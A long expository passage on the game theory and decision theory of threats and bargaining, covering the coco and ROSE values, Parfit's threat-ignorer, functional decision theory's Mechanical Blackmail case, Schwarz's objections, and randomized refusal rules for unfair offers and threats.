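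Suppose Alice and Bob start without buttons, and either can pay $2,000 to build one that works like Alice's. If only Alice builds one, she ends up with $12,750 after paying for it and Bob with $5,250. If both do, their threats cancel out and each is left with $8,000. Each is better off building a button whatever the other does, so both build one and end up $2,000 poorer than if neither had. By the coco value's standard, this is efficient because no one presses a button, but that standard applies only once the buttons exist, so it leaves out the $4,000 spent building them.

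The condition about losing actions is not as harmless as it looks. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve instead. If the car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can ask the driver to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

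*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains how the condition forces Bob to pay. Suppose Alice can only press the button, and Bob has a special option that gives both of them the coco payoffs. He would take it, since he would otherwise lose everything. If Alice then regains the option of leaving the button alone, the condition says this can't reduce what she gets. Bob's special option can now be removed, because it only duplicates something they could arrange anyway, and Alice still gets her $14,750. The weak step is giving Alice her choice back. Bob might well pay to avoid a disaster that nobody could prevent, but it doesn't follow that he should pay the same amount when Alice could just leave the button alone.

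### Rawls and Gauthier on the starting point

Philosophers had raised a related objection decades earlier. Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a dispute between two musicians in his 1955 book *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring rooms, and they can practise only at the same hour. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. A breakdown in bargaining therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew more evenings.

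John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this lets Matthew profit from a "threat advantage" that has nothing to do with fairness. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played the violin next door, the same method would let him drum as often as he liked. Rawls concluded that bargaining theory can't tell us what is just unless we first describe a morally acceptable starting point. He proposed that people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, which also prevents them from using their bargaining power.

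This objection applies to using the theory as a standard of fairness. Someone who uses it only to predict what Bob will pay can agree with Rawls. The objection is more damaging to Kalai and Kalai, who recommend the coco value to arbitrators partly because it is fair. An arbitrator following their advice would order Bob to pay $4,750 to someone whose only contribution was owning the button.

David Gauthier wanted a starting point that rational bargainers would have reason to accept even if they cared nothing for fairness. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he excluded from the disagreement point anything a party had gained by making others worse off, and judged whether someone was worse off by how they would have done without the other party. This resembles Frankfurt's baseline for coercion. Without Alice, Bob would have $10,000, so she can't use the button to lower his starting point. Gauthier's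 own rule for dividing the gains from cooperation also gives an equal split when money is transferable, but here there are no gains to divide, so Bob pays nothing.

Gauthier uses a story about masters and slaves to argue that rational agents would accept this baseline. The masters spend a lot on guards and whips, so they offer to free the slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them. Everyone is better off than under slavery. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only force had made the arrangement worth accepting. Similarly, if Bob agreed to pay Alice in monthly instalments and she dismantled the button, he would probably stop paying.

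The argument works best when the agreement removes the threat. If Alice takes the whole $4,750 at once, or keeps the button until the last instalment arrives, Bob has no later chance to reconsider. Masters who expect their slaves to stop working once freed can likewise keep the whips. Gauthier showed why bargains based on force tend to be unstable, but a threatener who can keep the force in place may still prefer such a bargain to a fair one.

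### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes a fix that needs no moral baseline. It keeps the equal split but requires the two sides' fallbacks to form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if talks fail, neither side could have done better by changing only its own fallback. A hostile fallback fails this test, because a threatener whose talks broke down would wish it had committed to something else. The hot-dog sellers still get $95 and $145, since going to the beach is an equilibrium. Alice would leave the button alone, so Bob pays her nothing.

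Games often have several equilibria, though, and some of them can reintroduce threats. Suppose Alice can choose whether to wire up the device that presses her button unless $1,000 arrives, while Bob decides whether to send the money. If she wires it up, Bob's best response is to pay, and if he pays, she loses nothing by having wired it up. Extortion is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which she does nothing and he sends nothing. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, which let the players coordinate using a shared random signal, partly because they are easier to compute. But any mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so Bob's payment here could be anything from $0 to $1,000. Diffractor admits having no principled way to choose among them, and says the problem gets worse with more than two players.

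Readers raised another problem in the comments. If only sincere fallbacks count, a person can gain by coming to sincerely want to do harm. Suppose Alice comes to enjoy destroying money enough to pay $600 for it. Pressing the button now leaves her $100 better off, so it becomes her BATNA. That fallback is worth $10,100 to her and nothing to Bob, so to split the gains from a deal equally, he must pay her $5,050. If the pleasure were worth only $499 to her, he would pay nothing, so a difference of a couple of dollars in Alice's tastes can cost Bob about $5,000.

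An alternative can also limit the bargain instead of serving as its starting point. Suppose the widget seller, who would accept $10 from a buyer willing to pay $20, gets a $12 offer from another buyer. If that offer became her disagreement point, an equal split would raise the price from $15 to $16. If it is only a limit, the price stays at $15, and only an offer above $15 would change it. Economists call this rule "deal-me-out". Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, use a similar idea for groups. They measure each person's gains from an individual disagreement payoff, as Nash did, but treat what a coalition could get by leaving only as a constraint on the agreement.

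If the button is treated as a limit and Alice gets no pleasure from pressing it, it is worth nothing to her, because pressing it would leave her with $9,500 and she already has $10,000. The rule removes the reward for threatening harm that would also leave the threatener worse off, but it still counts real alternatives like the landlord's other tenant. Under this rule, improving one's BATNA often doesn't change the deal, which would surprise most negotiators.

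### The ROSE value

Diffractor then proposed replacing the coco value with ROSE, short for random-order surplus extraction. A hypothetical coin toss decides which player has the initiative. That player commits to an action, expecting the other to respond selfishly, and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest joint total instead. The second player can then propose a better joint plan and keep whatever is left over, as long as the first player gets no less than before. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two orders.

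If the first hot-dog seller has the initiative, he takes the beach. The second seller would make $100 by joining him there, or $80 at the airport, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport and keeps $80. She then suggests that they swap places, which raises the total to $240. He still ends up with $80, and she gets the other $160. If she has the initiative, she takes the beach, where he could make $50 by joining her. She pays him $10 to accept the airport's $40 instead, which leaves him with $50 and her with $190. Averaged over the two cases, he gets $65 and she gets $175.

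Harming the second player doesn't help the first, because the first can collect only the difference between the joint total and what the second would get by acting selfishly. If Alice presses the button, the joint total falls by Bob's $10,000, but so does the amount he could get for himself. The difference doesn't grow, and she is $500 poorer. Under the ROSE value, Alice and Bob therefore keep $10,000 each. If she would enjoy pressing the button enough to come out $100 ahead, Bob pays her $100, which is much easier to defend than $5,050. By the same calculation, a village would give the strong bandits just over the 20 sacks they would gain from a fight.

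Diffractor proved a general version of this. Adding buttons to any game that let players destroy each other's payoffs, without loss to themselves and alongside any other action, doesn't change the ROSE values, however destructive the buttons are and however many players there are. For the simple case in which one player can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor also proved that ROSE is the only solution that resists threats in this sense and meets four further conditions, including never giving players less than they could guarantee themselves.

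The theorem covers only unconditional harm, which falls on Bob whatever he does. Diffractor acknowledges that a button that goes off only if Bob refuses is different. If Alice has the initiative, she wires up the device that presses the button unless $1,000 arrives, and a selfish Bob pays. If Bob has it, he commits to keeping his money, and a selfish Alice leaves the device alone. On average he pays $500. A device set to require $9,999 would work just as well on a selfish Bob, since he would still have a dollar left, and under the ROSE value he would then pay about $5,000.

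| What Alice can do | Coco value | Equal split from an equilibrium | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button at a cost of $500 | $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Press the button and come out $100 ahead | $5,050 | $5,050 | $100 |
| Wire it to go off unless $1,000 arrives | $4,750 | $0 to $1,000 | $500 |
| Wire it to go off unless $9,999 arrives | $4,750 | $0 to $9,999 | About $5,000 |

The amounts are what Bob pays. Under ROSE, he pays half of whatever Alice can demand, so threatening a worse harm helps her only if it lets her demand more. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the coco value, under which the payment grows with the harm itself. But most real threats, including Alice's original one, are conditional, and in the last row Bob pays slightly more under the threat-resistant solution than under the one it was meant to replace.

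ROSE also has trouble with honest trade. One reader described a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker gets nothing from throwing it away, so under ROSE the customer needs to pay only a cent. The reader suggested that if the ingredients cost $1, the baker could phone before baking and ask the customer to commit to paying $1.01. If she has an even chance of wanting bread, she could promise $2.02 for the times she does. The baker would still earn an average of only a cent per loaf, however much people like the bread.

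The result depends on which moves the game includes. If both parties can name a price, and the sale happens only if the prices match, the ROSE value splits the gain equally. In Diffractor's example, a widget worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other sells for $9. But the baker makes a profit by saying "pay this price or get no bread", which has the same form as the "pay $1,000 or I press the button" that lets Alice collect her $500. A solution that ignored all such conditional moves would leave the baker with a cent.

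Another reader questioned whether complete resistance to conditional threats would be desirable. Someone who defends their gold against a burglar is also making a conditional threat, because the defence makes stealing worse for the burglar and has no effect on a burglar who stays away. A solution that ignored this threat would favour the burglar. The responsiveness test had the same problem with the purse owner who fights back, and both the solution and the test seem to need a view about who owns what.

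Diffractor later reported that a candidate solution could handle conditional threats, but then found that it was still vulnerable to them. Diffractor then said a second candidate provably avoids the problem, though much work on it remained. By December 2024, Diffractor had not posted a full account of it.

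## The case for refusing threats

Diffractor's calculations assume that Bob is selfish and pays once Alice has wired up her device. He might do better by changing how he responds, so that she has no reason to wire it up. The argument is that responding to offers attracts more offers, and Bob gains from each one he accepts, while responding to threats attracts more threats, and he loses each time. Bob should therefore be willing to trade with Alice but act as if he hadn't heard her threats.

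Philosophers disagree about how much this argument proves. Derek Parfit thought it could be rational to become someone who ignores threats, even though ignoring a particular threat might still be irrational. Defenders of logical decision theory believe the refusal itself is rational.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who cannot deceive each other and who never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. Much like Schelling, he defined a threat as something that would be worse for the threatener to carry out, so nobody in this group can make a believable one. One of them could therefore gain by becoming what he called a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He would still make a threat only if he expected to benefit. He could demand the largest share of whatever the group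 produces with his help, or enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, including himself.

The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller would leave such a person alone, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out. Parfit thought that people who can't deceive each other would probably do best as trustworthy threat-ignorers. Others would include them in agreements that benefit everyone, because they keep their promises even when doing so is worse for them, and no one could enslave them.

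In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb that could destroy it. He becomes a threat-fulfiller and makes the other his slave by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he keeps dialling a secret number. But if the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, and the master can see this, the threats become useless and the slavery ends. The master might still make another threat by mistake, but that risk is small compared with what the slave stands to gain. The plan works because the master foolishly failed to commit himself in advance to ignoring any such change.

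Parfit then supposed that, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the other man has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The other man refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die. Parfit called him "rationally irrational". It was rational for him to become a threat-ignorer, and even to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, but it wasn't rational to ignore this threat and die over a coconut.

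Gauthier, whose starting point for bargaining excluded gains from harming others, took the opposite view. He argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traced how Gauthier had to revise this. At first, Gauthier required only that the agent had good reason to expect a better life when he acquired the disposition, and accepted that keeping the coconut would be rational. He later required the agent to still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made his life better. Parfit replied that being a threat-ignorer might have saved the man's life in the past. If so, by Gauthier's revised standard, the man should keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

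Parfit suggested that Gauthier could count only dispositions that are benefiting the agent at the time he acts. By that standard, the man should hand over the coconut. But the same standard allows people to break a promise whenever they can gain by breaking it secretly, and Gauthier had wanted to show that keeping promises is rational. It also gives little support to refusing threats, because being a threat-ignorer usually stops benefiting the agent once someone has made a threat anyway and means it.

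### Mechanical Blackmail

Logical decision theorists reach a different verdict by changing what an agent compares when choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out FDT, the version of logical decision theory (LDT) that philosophers have criticized most directly over blackmail.

In the Mechanical Blackmail case, a threatener has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly whether the target would pay, and she runs the program only if she predicts that he would. The program then sends him a letter with the demand.

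| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts payment, runs the program, and the target pays | Gains $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| She predicts refusal and doesn't run it | No change | No change |
| She wrongly predicts payment, runs it, and the target refuses | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider how an agent called Carl, who follows causal decision theory, would respond. By the time Carl reads the letter, the program is already running. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so he pays. The threatener sent the letter because she knew he would reason this way. An agent also pays if they follow evidential decision theory, which means choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

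Fiona, who follows FDT, reasons that the threatener has already worked out how she decides when a letter arrives, and that she is now working out the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different answer to the same sum. So when Fiona considers paying, she supposes that the threatener predicted this, so the letter arrives and she loses $1,000. When she considers refusing, she supposes that the threatener predicted that instead and never ran the program, so she loses nothing, and she therefore refuses.

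Fiona believes only that her decision and an accurate prediction of it must match. She doesn't believe that she is changing the past. When Carl considers refusing, he imagines that the program is running anyway, which in effect means imagining that a perfect predictor mispredicted his choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a threatener who makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs Fiona an average of $900, which is still less than the $1,000 she would lose by paying, so she refuses even with the letter in her hand. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost her $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since the two options break even at 0.1%.)

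More generally, if the threatener always carries out a threat that fails, Fiona should refuse when

(chance that a refuser receives the threat) / (chance that a payer receives it) < demand / harm

For Bob, the right-hand side is one in ten. FDT can therefore recommend paying. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the better the threatener must be at recognizing refusers before refusing makes sense. This comparison leaves out the option of refusing only some of the time.

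Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for calling Fiona's choice rational. Carl would pay to bind himself to refuse if he could do so before the threatener made her prediction. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. On its own, this argument looks like the step from a good disposition to a rational act that Parfit rejected. They put more weight on the fact that agents like Fiona lose less money on average. They claim that FDT seems to do best in all "fair" problems, roughly those in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on which theory it follows. They had no formal definition of fairness, but they had been unable to construct a fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

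### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has also made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on FDT's unusual way of comparing options. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question on an online forum, quotes it at length. He argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock, because behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources.

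Yudkowsky's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Yudkowsky's version, either player can also press Nuke, which gives both players −100. The players might be programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say.

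One player can now threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect. A target that responds to threats cooperates and gets 0 instead of −100. But a rock with "defect" written on it can't respond, so there is no point in threatening it. The other player can do no better than defect, and the rock gets 1 point, which is more than the responsive target gets.

An agent shouldn't copy the rock in every way, though. Two players who can read each other's code can agree to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which a rock can't do. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

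| Target | Points against a threatener who can predict it | Points against a partner who cooperates if the target will |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to threats and offers | 0 | 3 |
| Rock that always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Responds only to offers | 1 | 3 |

Yudkowsky made an exception for opponents who will accept losses to punish particular ways of making decisions. The person who posted the question imagined an opponent who occasionally nukes a rock to keep other victims obedient.

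The rock argument is easier to accept than Fiona's reasoning because it concerns what to build into an agent before anyone threatens it. Someone who follows causal decision theory can agree that programs should respond only to offers, since how he writes a program affects how others will treat it. But because the argument concerns only that earlier choice, it doesn't tell Carl what to do now that he has the letter and, unlike a rock, must decide whether to give in.

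### What the argument assumes

Both versions assume that the threatener can predict the target. Suppose Alice has a device that always carries out her threat after a refusal, but she can't tell who will pay. She gains $1,000 from each payer and loses $500 on each refuser, so threatening everyone is profitable if more than a third pay. A lone refuser among payers receives the same threat as everyone else and loses $10,000. Under FDT, however, an agent also considers everyone who makes decisions the same way. If more than two-thirds of Alice's targets reason alike and refuse, her threats stop being profitable. Refusing may therefore make sense for a large group of similar agents even when it wouldn't help one person acting alone.

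Carrying out the threat must also cost the threatener something, which is why refusing wouldn't protect the farmers from the strong bandits. The size of the cost matters too. If pressing the button cost Alice $9,000 instead of $500, she would need to be more than 90% sure that Bob would pay before threatening him. The threatener in Mechanical Blackmail would risk $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be about 99.9% sure, and even a slight doubt should stop her. This makes the case unusually favourable to refusing, since many real threats cost much less to carry out.

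Finally, the threatener must be making the threat only because she expects it to work, not because she enjoys causing harm or has committed to threatening people regardless of how she expects them to respond. This assumption is the hardest for a target to check, since a threatener may bluff, as the weak bandits did.

### Schwarz's dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he found the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper unconvincing when he refereed it for a journal. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A defender of FDT may say that people who refuse are less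 likely to receive such demands, but Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

He also disputes the claim that agents like Fiona do better, because whether they do depends on how one measures success. Suppose a million people like Carl and a million like Fiona each face the threatener who makes mistakes 0.09% of the time. Every Carl pays $1,000. Only 900 of the Fionas receive a letter, but they refuse and lose $1,000,000 each, so the average loss among all the Fionas is $900. But anyone who has received a letter does $999,000 better by paying, and Schwarz thinks a theory of rational choice should be judged mainly by how well it does in the situation an agent faces, however the agent got there.

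Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT. But he suggests that an agent can also be made to resist blackmail by changing what it wants. Someone with enough pride would rather see himself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit. Refusing is then rational for him even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. The example has the same structure as Alice's taste for destroying money, which turned her threat into a warning, except that here the unusual preference protects the target.

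Schwarz also objects to the way FDT takes into account the choices of everyone who reasons alike. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so by FDT he should have children, although he already exists and would be happier without them. One commenter replied that the father's choice must have been different, since the father's own existence didn't depend on it. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same.

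### The defenders' answers

Some of FDT's defenders replied in the comments on Schwarz's article. One pointed out that if the predictor is perfect, an agent who follows FDT can't be holding the letter, so it is a mistake to judge the theory by what would happen if the agent were holding it. The commenter added that if the predictor is imperfect, refusing turns out badly less often than it prevents a threat. Schwarz replied that he had meant an imperfect predictor, and that he didn't consider average success across a population an adequate test.

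Another defender challenged the assumption that "you" are the real target. A threatener who wants to predict your response may imagine you receiving the letter, and the imagined you would also believe that a letter had arrived. If the imagined you refuses, the threatener never sends a real letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's point is stronger if the threatener simulates the target's mind in detail, because the target may then be unable to tell whether he is the real person or the simulation. It is much weaker if the threatener relies on the target's reputation or on how similar people have behaved, because then there is no simulation that he could be.

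Another reply was that FDT allows Fiona to pay if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and every payer receives a demand, she should refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers less than once in a million times. Few people have met anyone who could predict them that well, and some of the feeling that one should obviously pay may come from doubting that such a blackmailer exists. Schwarz accepted that FDT sometimes recommends paying, but insisted that one can still describe a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right, so the reply only narrows the disagreement to cases with such a blackmailer.

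The same commenter objected to protecting agents from blackmail by giving them pride, because this confuses what an agent wants with how it should pursue it and leaves the faulty way of making decisions in place. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find the correct theory of choice, but someone who only wants an agent that people won't threaten may not care whether it refuses because of its theory or its pride.

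Schwarz's more technical complaint is that FDT is still only a sketch. If Fiona's decision procedure outputs "refuse", then supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false statement, so Fiona can't use the supposition to infer what the threatener would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares get around this by starting with a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output. They acknowledge that working out such a diagram from evidence may be the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the causal, evidential and functional theories using the same kind of diagram.

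Mechanical Blackmail is easy to solve once the diagram is given, but outside such examples it is often unclear what to draw. For instance, a kidnapper may choose a family because it is rich and most rich families pay. FDT's advice then depends on whether his expectation would change if this particular family made decisions differently, which is hard to determine.

### When the disagreement matters

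Parfit, Schwarz, and Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that people will threaten a known refuser less often, and that it can be worth becoming one. They disagree about what a target should do if he had not committed himself to refusing and knows that the threatener will carry out the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares think he should take into account the threats that his way of deciding prevents. Parfit and Schwarz think he should consider only what he can still affect.

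Neither side can refute the other without assuming its own view of what a choice is for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory of rationality should endorse its own use, and that causal decision theory fails this test because Carl would pay to stop following it in future cases. Parfit had already considered theories that tell people to believe a different theory, and he saw no contradiction in them. A belief, including one about rationality, may benefit us and still be false.

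The disagreement matters in practice for someone who must decide what to do after being threatened. Parfit allowed that people might be unable to become threat-ignorers unless they believed that ignoring threats was rational, and that they might need something like hypnosis to believe it. A person who plans to refuse but expects to reconsider once threatened may well end up giving in, and a threatener who can predict his behavior will know this. A program with a fixed rule doesn't reconsider, so its designer can follow causal decision theory and still build something that refuses.

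## Refusing some of the time

A program that always refuses can lose a great deal when someone threatens it by mistake. It can instead decide at random, giving in rarely enough that threatening it leaves the threatener worse off on average. This idea came from a different problem, how two parties who honestly disagree about what is fair can avoid ending up with nothing.

### Deals that are worse for both sides

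Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, imagined two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They therefore get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. Suppose the first program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the second cooperates in all four. The second would then get 9 points and the first 14. Yudkowsky thought the second program should refuse, even though 9 points is more than 8, because a program that accepted would get the same offer from everyone who read its code.

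Refusing every unfair bargain also rules out deals with a partner who sincerely believes that 11 points to 13 is fair. Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other side worse off than the fair one would. A program whose fair split is 12 points each could therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner. Both get more than 8, and the partner gains nothing by holding out, because it could have had 12. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

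In the comments, a reader proposed that the program choose at random, accepting the 11 to 13 split 80% of the time and otherwise defecting throughout. Its partner would average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as from an equal split, while the program itself would average 10.4. Another reader objected that the partner would lose nothing by insisting on the unfair split. The suggested fix was to accept slightly less often than 80% of the time.

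Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the discussion, proposed giving each side what the other considers its fair share. The program would get 11 points and its partner 12, which wastes less than the lottery. But under this rule, a player's claim affects only what the other player gets, so a slightly spiteful player could make an outrageous claim, or threaten to, without losing anything. Even a tiny penalty for claiming too much prevents this, so some waste is useful. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences.

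### Dividing ten dollars

The lottery is easiest to calculate in the ultimatum game, with $10 to divide. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer claims $6. If she accepts with probability *p*, he gets $6 × *p* on average. This is less than the $5 he could have had for certain whenever *p* is below 5/6. If he claims $9, the limit is 5/9. In general, the responder should accept an unfair split with a probability just below

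(proposer's fair share) / (share the proposer claims)

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page last edited in 2016, sets the chance of accepting a low offer just below the fair $5 divided by what the proposer would keep, by raising that fraction to the power 1.01. The responder then accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.99 and she averages $3.33. If he offers $1, his average falls to $4.97. He always does slightly worse by asking for more, but a small disagreement about fairness rarely costs them the whole $10.

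A simpler rule is to accept in proportion to the offer, so that the responder takes $4 out of $10 with a probability of 40%. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice. But the responder turns down half of all equal splits, so the proposer averages only $2.50 by offering $5, compared with $2.40 by offering $4. To discourage unfair offers, the responder only has to make them slightly less profitable than a fair one, and refusing more often than that mostly destroys money the two could have shared.

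The table shows how often a responder accepts each offer under the two rules, alongside the acceptance rates Yudkowsky cites from an experiment with human subjects.

| Offer to the responder | Yudkowsky's formula | In proportion to the offer | Human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | 40% | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | 30% | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | 10% | 20% |

People's refusal rate is close to the formula's for offers of $4 and much higher than the formula's for lower offers. Yudkowsky suggests that this could be sensible if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most people accept $3 with 70% probability and doves accept it with 90% probability. A proposer who offers $3 then averages $4.90 with most people and $6.30 with doves. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer can't tell which, offering $3 is more profitable than offering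 $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

A responder might also try to get more than half by changing how often she accepts. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an account of using the rule at work, asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. A proposer who cares only about money would then offer her two-thirds, but she would accept only four times in nine and average $2.96. She could fix this by always accepting offers of two-thirds, but a proposer who follows the same kind of rule can make that unprofitable too. If she insists on $6, he can offer it with a probability just below 5/6 and otherwise make an offer she will refuse. She then averages less than the $5 he considers fair, so she gains nothing by claiming more.

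### From unfair offers to threats

In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in a post that he also released as a paper. The target first works out what the threatener would have got from a fair arrangement. It then gives in with a probability low enough that the threat earns less than that. Suppose the threatener gets *F* from the fair arrangement, *W* if the target gives in, and *L* if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Threatening is unprofitable if *p*, the probability that the target gives in, satisfies

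*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *F*, or *p* < (*F* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*)

Samin's example is the game of Chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 points and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if both go straight, they crash and lose 100 points each. Samin's fair arrangement is a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2 points. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other can swerve with a probability just below (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97%. At exactly 97%, the committed driver averages 1.85 points, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver loses about 4 points on average, compared with 100 for never swerving and 1 for always swerving.

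Alice gets nothing from Bob if she leaves him alone, so *F* is zero. If her demand is *D* and carrying out the threat costs her *c*, the limit becomes

*p* < *c*/(*c* + *D*)

If Alice demands $1,000 and carrying out her threat costs her $500, Bob can pay just under a third of the time without making the threat profitable. Alice would also break even by threatening a crowd in which a third of the people always pay and the rest always refuse, but Bob can produce that fraction alone by rolling dice. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about (1/3 × $1,000) + (2/3 × $10,000) = $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he never paid and $1,000 if he always did.

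This is a much smaller improvement than in Chicken, because pressing the button costs Alice so little. The more a threat would hurt the threatener, the more often the target can afford to give in:

| Cost to Alice of pressing | Bob can pay just under | His average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% of the time | About $9,570 |
| $500 | 33% of the time | About $7,000 |
| $9,000 | 90% of the time | About $1,900 |

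In Mechanical Blackmail, where the threatener risks losing $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, Fiona could randomly refuse 0.1% of the time and pay otherwise. If a letter arrived anyway, she would lose about $2,000 on average, rather than the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. This makes refusing some of the time look far less reckless, provided that the threatener acts on her own average profit and can't predict whether Fiona will pay.

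Paying some of the time reduces Bob's average loss but deters Alice less. If he never pays, each threat costs her $500, but if he pays almost a third of the time, she loses almost nothing on average. He would do just as well by never paying if that prevented three in ten of the threats he would otherwise receive. He could also leave a margin by paying one time in four, which would make each threat cost her $125 on average but raise his own average loss to $7,750.

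Rolling dice doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about refusing. Bob is supposed to refuse on two rolls out of three, but if he follows causal decision theory, he will pay even on those rolls unless he has bound himself to obey the dice. If Alice can predict this, the odds he announced won't deter her.

### When the target has to guess

The formula requires Bob to know what pressing the button would cost Alice. If he thinks it would cost her $500 and pays a third of the time, but the true cost is $400, Alice makes an average profit of about $67 per threat. Samin advises never giving in if one knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. With partial information, the target should give in with a probability low enough to make the threat unprofitable under any plausible payoffs.

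This gives threateners an unusual reason to lie. Alice would normally want Bob to think that pressing the button would hurt her very little, since he is then more likely to believe she will do it. If he follows Samin's rule, she also gains by making him think it would hurt her a lot, because he will then pay more often.

Bluffing causes a similar problem, since a threatener who backs down after a refusal avoids the cost. If Alice presses the button only half the time when Bob refuses, her average cost is $250 and his limit falls from a third to a fifth. If she never presses it, any chance that he will pay makes threatening him worthwhile. The rule also doesn't work against the strong bandits, or against a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage, because they would go ahead even if nobody ever gave in.

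### When both sides mean well

Random refusal works best when the parties have a small, honest disagreement about what is fair. For example, the proposer who put in $1 of his own might offer $4.50 to a responder who thinks $5 is fair. Under the lottery, she accepts about 91% of the time, whereas a strict cutoff would leave them both with nothing.

Yudkowsky's online novel *Planecrash* teaches the rule through children who divide 12 sweets. When one child offers another 5 and keeps 7, the second child accepts with probability just below 6/7. A child whose offer is refused isn't supposed to take it as a punishment, since everyone knows the odds follow from a difference of opinion. The children sometimes offer an extra sweet to be safe, or hand one back after accepting because they think they got too much.

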